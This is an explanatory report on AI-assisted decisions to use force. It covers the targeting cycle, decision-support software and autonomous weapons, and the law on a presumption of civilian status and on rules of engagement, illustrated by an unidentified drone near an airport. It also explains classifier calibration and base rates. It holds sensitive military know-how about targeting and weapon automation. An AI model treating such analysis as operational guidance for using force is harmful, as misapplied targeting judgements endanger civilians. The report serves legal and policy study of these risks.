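# AI-assisted decisions to use force in ambiguous situations, and where armed forces meet civilian institutions

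## How armed forces, civilian institutions and automated systems meet

An AI-assisted decision to use force is a military decision about whether to attack a possible target that software has helped to find, label or rank. Usually a person makes the decision with the software's output on a screen, but with some weapons no person picks the particular target. These decisions are hardest where soldiers and civilians use the same sky, land or power lines. Harmless and dangerous objects can look alike on a sensor there, and often a civilian body, such as a control tower, a school board or a grid operator, has the information needed to tell them apart.

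### Four kinds of contact

Shared airspace is the most familiar place where armed forces and civilian institutions meet. Airliners, air ambulances, hobby drones and fighter jets all use it, and some airfields have a passenger terminal on one side of the runway and a squadron on the other. Air-traffic controllers identify aircraft through flight plans, radio calls and transponders, which broadcast an aircraft's identity. But transponders can fail, small drones often carry none, and an air-defence crew a kilometre away may not hear what the controllers hear.

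Military sites can gradually become civilian ones without looking different from above. When an army closes a base, the barracks may become classrooms and the sick bay a public clinic. Other civilian buildings stand just outside the fences of working bases. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021) lets planners with a target near a school rule out the aim points closest to it, or allow only certain weapons against those points. These precautions work only if someone has recorded that the school is there.

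NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2021), uses "dual-use" for any facility with both a military and a civilian function, including the control systems of an industrial plant. Dual use does not by itself make a bridge a lawful target. Commanders have to judge whether it is a military objective, and then whether the civilian harm would be out of proportion to the military gain. The answer can change within a week, depending on who is using the bridge.

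Governments also send troops to help police, border agencies and disaster services at home, usually in peacetime. The counter-drone weapons near El Paso, Texas, are a recent example. Outside armed conflict, NATO still requires a legal assessment before any targeting action, but a different body of law applies.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces do not normally settle on an attack in one go. They work through a targeting cycle, a series of steps from a commander's aim to the strike and its assessment. NATO's version has six phases. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, use a shorter model with four phases and mark where AI has entered it. Laid over NATO's six, the picture is roughly this:

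1. The commander sets objectives and limits. Staff turn political direction into a plan, pick from the sets of targets that NATO's governing council has approved, and give first guidance on the no-strike list, the register of protected sites. Blanchard and Bruun regard AI at this stage as more an aspiration than a reality, though wargaming software may shape the objectives indirectly.

2. Staff develop targets. Analysts identify each candidate, locate it and describe what it does. A board with legal advisers on it then decides whether the candidate is valid. Valid targets go on a target list, some with restrictions attached, and protected sites go on the no-strike list. AI is reportedly already at work here. Software can, for instance, compare a person's daily habits with those of people already under suspicion, and nominate that person as a target if the two correlate.

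3. Planners match weapons to targets and estimate the damage to civilians. Software is nothing new in this phase. The U.S. military has a standard program for estimating what a weapon will do to a target, and another, which it has made mandatory, for estimating collateral damage. A more recent arrival is a chatbot that one American start-up has advertised as a help in choosing munitions.

4. The commander ranks the targets and approves them. The approved list is a formal order to engage. No new software need enter at this point, but the candidates, their ranking and the damage estimates may all have come through software already.

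5. Units plan and carry out the mission. Software helps them follow targets that move. An Israeli system known as "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses phone-location data to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. Autonomous weapons act in this phase and in no other.

6. Staff assess the result, civilian casualties included, sometimes with software that estimates damage, and the findings feed the next round.

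In the joint targeting cycle, the weapon is fired in phase five, but the decision to use it takes shape from phase one. Dorsey and Bo (2025) make this point in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* to dispute the common description of such software as a mere aid. Using reported Israeli practice since October 2023 as their case study, they argue that these systems now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can narrow or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. The American platform Maven is used in the same part of the cycle. Reports of wartime practice are hard for outsiders to check, and they are better evidence of where the software is used than of how carefully officers reviewed its output. The structural risk is not limited to one army, however. Where several systems feed a single decision,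 an error in one can carry through to the rest, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### Days, minutes and seconds

The U.S. Air Force usually takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare an air tasking order, the document that assigns a day's missions, and as many as five of these orders are in progress at once. Strikes that go through this full cycle are called "deliberate" targeting. Staff know the target exists and have validated it, and an aircraft is either scheduled to attack it or waiting on call.

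"Dynamic" targeting deals with targets that appear too late to be included in the plan, such as a missile launcher that leaves its shed at noon. The crew may have only minutes to act. The Air Force formally keeps every check, since it holds that dynamic targeting differs only in timing, and it advises commanders to run the steps at the same time instead of one after another. But a lawyer who would have had two days to review a file may have only two minutes to review a video feed, which is unlikely to be an equivalent check.

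NATO has a separate category, "combat engagement", for attacks that serve the mission but leave no time for either process. Self-defence is outside the procedure altogether, and nothing in the doctrine limits necessary and proportionate force against an attack that is under way or imminent. No board meets in the seconds before a crew shoots at something flying towards it, and the validation, no-strike list and damage estimate that provide much of the protection for civilians in a planned strike may play no part. The crew relies on its rules of engagement (the orders that state when it may fire), its training and the information on its screen.

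### Decision support, automatic defences and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system analyses data, such as satellite images, radar, social media posts or phone signals, and offers people labels, target nominations or courses of action. It does not itself release a weapon. Armed forces have had decision-support software since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). The early versions ran on elaborate hand-written decision trees. Newer ones rely on machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from large amounts of data. The change matters most when an output is wrong, because an engineer can find the mistake in a hand-written rule by reading it, whereas the user of a learned model may have no way to find out why it gave its answer.

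The ICRC accepts that careful use of decision support could also reduce harm to civilians, and suggests tools that track where civilians are or recognise the emblems of protected sites.

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the system's sensors measure features of its surroundings, such as heat, shape or speed. If the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target, the weapon applies force. The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where.

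This definition does not require AI. Landmines meet it, as do older automatic defences such as the close-in guns that warships use against incoming missiles and the active protection systems that shield armoured vehicles. Many of these defences follow fixed rules, such as firing at any object that approaches faster than a set speed and on a set heading. The defences have a fairly reassuring record, but the conditions behind it are narrow. According to the ICRC, forces typically use autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. Most of the weapons operate where there are no civilians, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time. A ship's gun easily meets those conditions on the open sea but would not beside a passenger runway. Dual-use objects such as bridges also fit them poorly, because whether a bridge is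 a military objective depends on context that a generalised profile does not capture.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems also differ in how their mistakes cause harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one will attack it unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun draw this contrast and then qualify it with the example of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In manual mode, a Patriot detects and selects the target, and the operator decides whether to engage. In "auto-fire" mode, it engages without waiting for the operator. A crew can therefore turn the same equipment from a decision aid into an autonomous weapon by changing a setting.

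### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often sort these arrangements by the human's role. With a human "in the loop", the weapon does not fire until a person acts, as with a Patriot in manual mode. With a human "on the loop", it fires unless a person stops it, as with a Patriot in auto-fire mode. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can step in once the weapon is active, as with a buried mine.

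This vocabulary describes which controls each person has, but not what they know, how long they have to decide, or how much the software has already filtered. Two officers may both be in the loop, though one has an afternoon, the raw video and a colleague who disagrees with her, while the other has ten seconds and a red box on a screen labelled "hostile". If both approve a strike, an official account could truthfully describe each strike as a human decision. The ICRC worries that the second officer becomes a "human rubber stamp", someone who attacks on the basis of the system's output alone. Part of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, which grows stronger under pressure. Blanchard and Bruun describe a similar figure, the "passive approver". Neither work measures how often this happens, but the argument still shows why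 the label "in the loop" is weak evidence of human judgement.

The label "out of the loop" can also hide human decisions. A commander who lays anti-tank mines across a fenced field is out of the loop when one explodes, but he chose the kind of target, the place and the length of time, and he put up the fence. An autonomous weapon carries out general decisions that people made earlier, and the quality of those decisions can matter more than whether anybody is watching a screen when it fires. Judging how much a person decided requires knowing what they could have found out and changed before the weapon fired.

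### An object beside the runway

A situation is ambiguous when the available information fits both a threat and something harmless, and waiting carries risk.

An air base shares a fence with a city airport. At dusk its radar detects a small object six kilometres out, flying at 30 metres a second towards the base's fuel depot. The object sends no transponder signal, and nobody answers on the radio. An airliner is on final approach behind it. The base's decision-support software labels the object "probable attack drone". If the object holds its course, it will reach the depot in 200 seconds.

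As far as the crew knows, the object could be an armed drone, a surveyor's drone that the airport approved without telling the base, or a microlight aircraft with a dead transponder. The U.S. Air Force separates three levels of identification: whether something is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of craft it is; and, where possible, what it intends. The software's output is only a guess about the type, but a tired crew could easily treat it as also establishing whether the object is hostile and what it intends.

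It is harder to identify a drone operator's intent than the type of drone. The same model can film a roof or carry explosives, and a drone flying towards the depot may be heading for the runway lights beyond it.

Uncertainty about location is easy to overlook. NATO defines positive identification as reasonable certainty that something is a valid military objective, and its two components are function and location. The radar position has some error. A shot that misses, or the wreckage after a hit, could fall on the nearby passenger terminal.

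Even the time left is a guess, because the crew has 200 seconds only if the object is heading for the depot. If the base's gun needs the last 40 seconds to stop the object at a safe distance, the crew has 160 seconds to find out more. A call to the control tower might take 60 of those seconds, but it might also settle the matter if the right person answers. If doubt remains, the law and the rules of engagement govern what the crew must do.

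If the crew fires and the object is the microlight, the pilot dies, and falling wreckage may kill people on the ground. If the crew holds fire and the object is an armed drone, the people at the depot die.

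## What the law and rules of engagement require when facts are in doubt

The crew beside the runway has 160 seconds to decide about an object it cannot identify. What the law allows it to do then depends on whether there is an armed conflict. In an armed conflict, international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) governs attacks. In peacetime, the crew has only the right of self-defence and whatever policing powers its government has given it. In either case, rules of engagement can narrow what the law allows.

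### The presumption of civilian status

The main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty whose official text appears in the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). Its basic rule is distinction, which means that forces may attack fighters and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose that protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

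Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship. If an attacker doubts whether the enemy is using such an object to make an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not.

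Article 52(3) applies to doubt about how people are using a recognisable civilian building, such as a school. It does not clearly cover a dot on a radar screen that could be a weapon or a light aircraft, because there the doubt is about what the object is. Article 50(1) helps if somebody may be on board. Otherwise the protection has to come from the attacker's separate duty to verify the target.

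According to the encyclopaedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in December 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. Distinction and proportionality still bind these states as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states rather than from signing a treaty. The presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt is less firmly established as customary law, because the United States long denied that it was part of it.

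As late as December 2016, the Pentagon advised American forces in its *Law of War Manual* that there was no legal presumption of civilian status, according to Defence Connect's *Presumed civilian status added to US Law of War*. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts write in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series that the Pentagon's stated concern was that a presumption would put civilians in more danger, because an enemy who benefits from doubt has a motive to hide among them.

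The Pentagon changed its position in July 2023. Its Law of War Manual now requires commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. As written, this goes further than Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I, because it covers any object and not only those normally dedicated to civilian purposes. The United States is still not a party to the treaty, and the manual is guidance for American forces that does not bind anyone else.

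The manual sets a modest standard for overcoming the presumption: a commander needs an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective, and "mere speculation" is not enough. The manual deliberately does not fix a standard of proof. It lists circumstances that bear on what is reasonable, including the time available, the risk to civilians if the commander is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage.

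Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former intelligence officer, doubts in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series that the change will alter much, since in his experience commanders never simply assumed that a target was legitimate. He objects that the standard is unclear, and argues that telling jurors a defendant is innocent until proven guilty means almost nothing unless they also know how much proof they need. "Good faith" normally describes an honest state of mind, while a ban on speculation implies that some objective facts must support the belief. It is therefore unclear whether a commander meets the manual's standard if he attacks on an honest belief that no reasonable officer would share.

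In another post in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* series, a lawyer who advised on targeting under the older guidance argues that no adviser can state how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Advisers who cite it need to be able to do so, because nearly every targeting operation involves some doubt. Every military practitioner the lawyer had spoken to disliked the change. In the second part of the post, the lawyer asks whether the presumption adds anything to the older duty to act in good faith on the available information.

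The presumption of civilian status does add something, though less than the word "presumption" suggests. If nobody has any information about a person, it forbids the attack, and a commander cannot justify attacking by saying he was unable to rule out that the person was a fighter. A program that marks everything without a transponder as hostile reverses the presumption, and a crew that fires on that label alone is basing its belief only on missing information.

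### The two-part test for dual-use objects

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

A bridge that carries army lorries passes the first part of the test because of how it is used. If the army has since moved to another valley and has no plan to return, destroying the bridge gains the attacker little, so it probably fails the second part. A power station that supplies both a radar and a hospital is a harder case. It contributes to military action while the radar draws on it, but if the radar has a generator that starts within seconds, cutting the power may bring no definite advantage.

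"Purpose" in this test means intended future use, so an attacker sometimes has to judge a plan it cannot observe. The test also depends on present circumstances, so a correct entry in a target file can become wrong when those circumstances change.

On the usual reading, a dual-use object that passes both parts of the test is a military objective as a whole. The hospital's need for power is considered in the next question, which is how much civilian harm the attack would cause.

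### Proportionality and precautions

Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test compares the harm and the advantage the commander expected, so the actual outcome does not determine whether the decision was lawful. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the usual standard as that of the reasonable military commander, meaning what a trained and competent officer would decide in similar conditions.

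Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. If two targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians less. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

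The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew et al., 2009) lists these duties in the order a staff officer would meet them. It is a model, written for the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, that any country's forces could adopt. Its eleven-step checklist begins with authority to attack and the no-strike list, then treats the two parts of the military-objective test as separate questions. An officer who expects civilian harm must next look for a safer target with the same advantage, take all feasible precautions and consider a warning. The officer judges whether the remaining harm would be excessive only after taking these steps. The last step, permission to attack, includes an order to keep monitoring and to reassess if circumstances change.

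Commanders must look for ways to reduce civilian harm before they judge whether the remaining harm is proportionate. Suppose a commander expects an attack on a radio mast to kill two civilians and judges that the mast's military value justifies their deaths. If the two are cleaners who leave at six, and the mast will still be there at seven, attacking at five is unlawful however valuable the mast is. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), a journal article by Dorsey, treats precautions as duties that commanders must exhaust before and during the proportionality assessment. Software that gives a casualty estimate without also showing the option of a later hour or a smaller weapon puts proportionality ahead of precautions.

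The duty to cancel also depends on someone still receiving information and being able to stop the attack. That becomes difficult once a missile is in flight or a crew is looking only at the target.

### How rules of engagement fit with law and policy

Governments seldom let their forces use every power the law gives them. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference book for American military lawyers, describes rules of engagement as a combination of law, national policy and the needs of the mission. Cole and colleagues write that these rules may restrict attacks more than the law does, but must never permit an unlawful attack. For example, a commander might rule out any attack with foreseeable civilian harm, or order a unit to disable a target instead of destroying it.

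The American standing rules date from June 2005 and were still current when the handbook appeared. Parts are secret, but the public parts define the main terms and set out the right of self-defence. Particular missions may have further measures.

Armed forces differ on what commanders may do when the rules of engagement do not mention a measure. Under the American standing rules, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless someone has restricted it or reserved the right to approve it. Under the Sanremo model, commanders must assume that they have no authority for an unmentioned measure beyond self-defence. Two allied crews could therefore read the same rules and reach opposite conclusions. The United States takes the more restrictive approach at home, where its separate rules for the use of force require the defence secretary's approval for any weapon or tactic they do not list.

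Soldiers learn a much shorter version of the rules, often from a card. The *Operational Law Handbook* advises those who write the cards to use short sentences and avoid qualified language, because nobody consults a card in a crisis. The advice is sensible, but it leaves little room for the qualifications needed when facts are in doubt.

### Positive identification

The *Operational Law Handbook* describes two ways American commanders can be authorised to fight. If the proper authority has declared a force hostile, units may attack its members based on their status alone, unless they are surrendering or out of the fight through wounds or sickness. Otherwise, a unit needs to see a hostile act or hostile intent before it attacks. Attacks based on status depend heavily on correct identification, because the target's behaviour may not show that they belong to the hostile force.

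Rules of engagement therefore require positive identification, which American rules have defined as "reasonable certainty". Cole and colleagues offer commanders several ways to specify how a target must be identified. One rule requires identification by eye, with binoculars or a periscope if necessary. Another requires sight plus a chosen number of other means, such as an electronic "friend or foe" reply, thermal imaging, the object's flight path or its behaviour since radar first detected it. A third does not require sight and lets the commander specify any combination of means.

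These rules require a list of sources instead of a degree of certainty, and even a tired crew can check a list. The 2009 list has no entry for an automated label, though it does have a catch-all for other means. A label that a program derives from the radar track is not independent of that track, so a commander who asks for two independent means and accepts both has only one. The same rules let a commander bar information from a named source, which would be a simple way to keep a new tool out of identification until it has proved reliable.

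### Hostile act and hostile intent

The American standing rules define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or other designated persons or property. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force against them. The terms also cover force, or the threat of it, that impedes the mission of American forces.

The standing rules let forces at any level judge whether a threat is imminent, based on all the facts and circumstances known to them at the time. The rules keep the term flexible, adding that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". A gunner who waits until a missile has launched may have waited too long. But the further ahead a threat may lie, the more a judgement of intent depends on predicting someone's plans.

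Cole and colleagues require two elements, capability and intention, and a reasonable belief that an attack is imminent. They list possible signs:

- aiming a weapon
- flying an attack profile
- closing to the range at which a weapon could be released
- illuminating a unit with radar or a laser
- passing on targeting information
- laying mines, or preparing to
- failing to respond to a query or warning

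They warn that no checklist can settle whether someone has hostile intent. Several of the signs describe position and speed, which sensors measure well, but innocent people can show the same signs. For example, an airliner on approach descends steadily towards a fixed point, and a pilot whose radio has failed does not respond.

### Self-defence and escalation of force

A hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent gives a unit the right to defend itself. American unit commanders also have an obligation to defend their units. Mission rules cannot remove this right or obligation, although a commander may limit how individual soldiers use self-defence. Some other countries treat unit self-defence only as a right, and some let higher authority restrict it.

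The two sets of rules also differ on necessity. Under the American rules, a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent is enough to establish it. Forces should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw when time and circumstances permit, but the *Operational Law Handbook* states that de-escalation is not required. Cole and colleagues allow force only if peaceful alternatives are exhausted, unavailable or insufficient. Their wording gives the crew beside the runway a stronger reason to telephone during the 160 seconds.

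In self-defence, proportionality means limiting the nature, duration and scope of force to what the defender needs to meet the threat decisively. It does not mean weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and both texts warn against confusing the two. A commander may set stricter limits on civilian harm in the rules for a mission, but those limits generally do not apply to self-defence. In an armed conflict, the humanitarian rules still protect bystanders when a crew fires defensively, but the crew's own card may not mention those rules.

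Escalation of force means starting with milder measures and moving to deadlier ones if they fail. The Sanremo sequence runs from being present, through warnings, physical pressure and batons, to firearms. Escalation also helps soldiers gather information. At a well-designed checkpoint, signs, barriers and tyre strips slow a car down, and the driver's reaction, such as braking at a warning light, gives soldiers evidence of his intentions that a camera could not have given them before he reacted.

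The method works best where defenders control the ground and have time. The *Operational Law Handbook* notes that it is much harder to use for convoys and foot patrols. An air base falls between these cases. Its defenders cannot move a fuel depot to see whether an aircraft follows, as a ship's crew can by changing course, and warning shots would be unwise when an airliner is on final approach.

In Afghanistan, both broad and narrow approaches to self-defence carried risks. Gaston (2017), in a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, linked the broad American use of hostile intent to civilian casualties. She also reported that most European states take a narrower approach rooted in domestic law, which left their soldiers less able to respond to ambiguous or indirect threats. A British soldier told her that this meant a much higher risk of deaths on his own side. Both approaches leave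 soldiers in doubt about some threats, but they divide the resulting risks differently between soldiers and the people around them.

### The law-enforcement standard

A stricter standard applies when soldiers do police work. The usual source for it is the UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials (1990), which are not a treaty. They cover soldiers who exercise police powers. Officials may fire at people only against a grave danger to life, above all an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. They may kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. They should also identify themselves and give a clear warning, unless doing so would be dangerous or plainly pointless.

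Under this standard, neither membership of an enemy group nor military advantage justifies killing someone. An officer who can safely arrest a gunman must do so, whereas a soldier in battle may generally shoot an enemy fighter who has not surrendered.

Property also receives less protection. The *Operational Law Handbook* has a training exercise for operations short of war in which somebody tries to steal ration packs. The soldier may use some force to stop the theft, but not deadly force. If the thief threatens to kill him, the soldier may shoot to save his own life, though not to save the rations. Cole and colleagues offer a rule that permits deadly force in a borderline case, where damage to property would itself put lives at risk. A fuel depot with people inside would be an example.

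### Can "reasonable certainty" be a percentage?

No treaty states how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. The 2023 American law of war manual rejects a fixed standard of proof, and there is no agreed numerical value for "reasonable certainty".

The arguments for a numerical threshold are mostly practical. Advisers need a standard they can apply, and two units with the same evidence should reach the same answer. Software makes the choice of a threshold harder to avoid, because a program that labels sensor readings usually has a cut-off that somebody chose. Corn has proposed a middle course, in which the amount of information a commander needs varies with the operational context. Critics of his proposal replied that "reasonableness" is the best clarity anyone can hope to offer. Both sides agreed that objective facts, not just the commander's sincerity, must support an attack.

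A single percentage has serious defects as a legal standard. A score for the type of craft, for instance, does not cover whose it is or where it is going. The same threshold can be too strict in an empty field and too lax beside a passenger terminal. People can calculate a threshold only after they judge how bad it would be to use force wrongly and how bad it would be to hold back wrongly. A score also does not show whether a telephone call could settle the matter.

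If a system's confidence scores are accurate and a force attacks 200 targets, each scored at 90 per cent, it should expect about 20 of them to be wrong. An officer may find each decision reasonable on its own but the total number of errors intolerable. Because the law applies to each attack separately, it does not readily account for that total.

A non-combatant casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher approval. The United States has used such values, and so have allies in coalition operations. Dorsey also cites an operator's account, reported by *+972 Magazine*, that Israeli forces could bomb any man who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two without special permission, even if up to 20 civilians would die. She objects that a fixed value reduces a judgement about one attack to arithmetic, and that decision-support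 software will speed this up by producing the casualty estimates automatically.

Her objection is strongest where officers treat the value as a finding that the strike is lawful. Used as a rule about who must approve a strike, the value can restrain junior officers by sending difficult cases to their superiors. But a strike expected to kill three civilians can be disproportionate even under a limit of ten, if the target is one lorry that will be just as easy to hit tomorrow on an empty road. Similarly, it can be sensible to require a minimum identification score before an attack, but meeting that minimum does not by itself justify attacking.

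### What the commander knew, or could have found out

A second dispute is over which information to judge a commander on. American texts refer to information "available at the time", and the standing rules on self-defence refer to facts known to American forces. When it released the 2023 revision, the Department of Defense stressed that the law does not prevent commanders from acting at "the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment of that information. The worry is that a tribunal will judge with hindsight, since once the outcome is known it is easy to identify a radio call that would have changed it.

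Article 57, however, requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, and a commander who keeps himself ignorant does not meet that duty. To assess proportionality, the trial judges in the Yugoslavia tribunal's Galić case (2003) asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances would have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. The better reading is that a commander must first take the feasible steps to find out, and then decide reasonably on the information he has. Facts that nobody could have discovered in time do not count against him. Whether a careless but honest mistake is also a crime is a separate question.

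Much then depends on what counts as "available". An airport clerk may have a record of the survey flight in a booking system that the base cannot open. The crew does not know about the flight and perhaps cannot find out in 160 seconds, but the base commander had months to arrange a shared list or a direct line. What is feasible therefore differs between the crew and the people who planned the defence of the base, and Article 57 covers those who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them.

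### The object beside the runway under three sets of rules

In the first case, the country is at war and its enemy has been sending drones against air bases. Additional Protocol I counts defensive fire against an adversary as an attack, so the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions all apply. An enemy attack drone is a military objective, and the crew need not show that it is about to strike, but they do not know that this object is an enemy attack drone. Calling the tower takes 60 of the 160 seconds, so it is feasible, and skipping the call would be hard to defend.

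If the tower has no information about the object, the crew has 100 seconds left. The object's course and silence, the recent drone attacks and the label "probable attack drone" may support a reasonable belief. If they do, the crew still has to consider where the wreckage will fall, and it might use some of the remaining time to let the airliner pass or the object clear the terminal.

In peacetime, on a tense border, the crew has to rely on self-defence, so it must judge what the object is about to do rather than what it is. The object is closing on the depot, its path resembles an attack, and it does not answer. These are three of the signs on the Sanremo list, but a microlight with a dead radio would show the same three. The public part of the American standing rules has no equivalent of the presumption of civilian status. The crew must reasonably believe that an attack is imminent, and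 it may reach that belief without learning what type of craft the object is.

Finally, suppose the country is at peace and the crew is helping the police to protect the site. Shooting down an unmanned drone is not lethal force against a person, though falling wreckage may kill someone. If a pilot may be on board, the crew can fire only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Sounding the alarm and evacuating the depot becomes a serious alternative, because the crew would then be protecting only fuel.

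Small changes in the facts separate the three regimes further:

| What the crew learns | Attack in armed conflict | Self-defence | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is an enemy military drone, and it has turned for home | May fire, if expected civilian harm is not excessive | May not fire once the threat has ended | May not fire once the danger to life has ended |
| It is the surveyor's drone or the microlight, and harmless | May not fire | May not fire | May not fire |
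| It is still unknown and closing, with people in the depot | May fire only on a reasonable belief that it is a military objective | May fire on a reasonable belief that an attack is imminent | May fire only to protect life, if nothing milder will do |
| It is still unknown and closing, but the depot is empty | The same test applies, and the fuel may still count as military advantage | Depends on whether the national rules protect the property | May not fire if somebody may be on board |

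An American crew at home might not know which set of rules applies. According to the text the Department of Defense (2023) released under a freedom-of-information request, the standing rules of engagement cover air defence of the homeland, while the separate rules for the use of force cover security duties at military installations on American soil. An unidentified object flying over a base fence could plausibly fall under either. Someone has to decide which rules apply before the object appears, because the crew will need its 160 seconds for the telephone call.

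## How software turns uncertain signals into a label or a reading of intent

The radar measures little more than returned radio energy. Software infers the rest through a series of estimates before the label "probable attack drone" appears on the crew's screen, and the label omits most of the accumulated uncertainty.

### From an echo to an alert

The first step is detection. A radar receives echoes from birds, rain, lorries and the ground as well as from aircraft, and the software keeps only the echoes that stand out from the background. A small plastic drone may return about as much energy as a large bird, so a radar set to detect every such drone will also detect many birds.

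The software then joins detections into a track. If the radar picks up an echo and, two seconds later, a second echo 60 metres away, the software may treat both as one object flying at 30 metres a second. Sometimes it joins a drone's echo to a bird's by mistake. The track then contains a sharp turn that neither made, and a later stage of the software may count that turn as evidence of evasion.

Fusion matches tracks and reports from different sensors and merges those that seem to belong to the same object. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the American data company Palantir, which draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. Palantir says MetaConstellation can notify operators automatically when the data meet rules they have set. Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the company's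 marketing without checking it.

Finally, a classifier compares the track with patterns it has learned from labelled examples and gives each category a score. It might give the object beside the runway 0.81 for "attack drone", 0.12 for "bird" and 0.07 for "light aircraft". If the top score exceeds a set threshold, the crew gets an alert with only that label and doesn't see the 0.07 score for a light aircraft, which would have a pilot on board.

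The American military does this on a very large scale with its Maven Smart System, which Palantir also builds. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the version at U.S. Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search live drone and satellite video and put a yellow box around each possible target, which an analyst then confirms or rejects. Armies want this help because they collect far more images than people can look at. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery.

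### What a score means

A score of 0.81 for "attack drone" can be read as a probability only if the system is calibrated, meaning that about 81 of every 100 objects with that score are attack drones. Neural networks often give scores that are too high. Engineers can correct this by running the network on examples it has not seen, comparing its scores with how often it was right, and rescaling the scores to match.

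A system can be well calibrated without being useful. If one in a hundred tracks over an airport is hostile, a program that gives every track a 1 per cent chance of being hostile is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help identify the hostile ones.

Checking calibration requires knowing the truth afterwards, which is hard in war. An army may find out what it hit, but it seldom identifies everything it left alone, and a record of strikes cannot show how many threats the software missed.

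Calibration also depends on the mix of objects. A developer may well test a classifier on equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks, because that efficiently shows whether it can separate them. The mix over a real airport is very different, which changes the probability that an alert is correct.

### Ten hostile tracks in a thousand

The base rate is the share of real threats among everything a system examines. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, and the software classifies both hostile and harmless tracks correctly 95 per cent of the time. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 hostile tracks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 990 harmless ones, or 49.5. The crew receives about 59 alerts, of which only 16 per cent are for hostile tracks.

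The software's stated accuracy is correct. On a test set of 500 hostile and 500 harmless tracks, it would raise 500 alerts, and 95 per cent of them would be real. If a developer calibrated the score on that test set, the screen would show "95 per cent" for an alert over the airport, where the correct figure is 16 per cent.

The base rate can change overnight. If a raid is under way and 100 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile, about 68 per cent of alerts are correct. A crew is therefore right to take an alert more seriously during a raid, provided it has evidence of one and is not just still afraid after yesterday's raid. The software will not make this adjustment unless somebody enters the new rate.

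Overall accuracy is a poor guide when threats are rare. A program that never raised an alert would classify 990 of the original 1,000 tracks correctly, or 99 per cent, but would miss every attack. The 95 per cent system is far more useful, though mainly for ruling threats out. It leaves about 941 tracks unflagged, of which an average of only 0.5 are hostile.

A second cue can greatly raise the probability that a flagged track is hostile, if it is independent of the first. Before any alert, the odds that a track is hostile are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A hostile track is 19 times as likely as a harmless one to set off an alert (95 per cent against 5), so an alert moves the odds to 19 to 99, which is the 16 per cent found above. A second independent cue of equal quality multiplies the odds by 19 again, to 361 to 99, or about 78 per cent. However, a crew that requires both cues will miss about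 one hostile track in ten, compared with one in twenty for a single cue.

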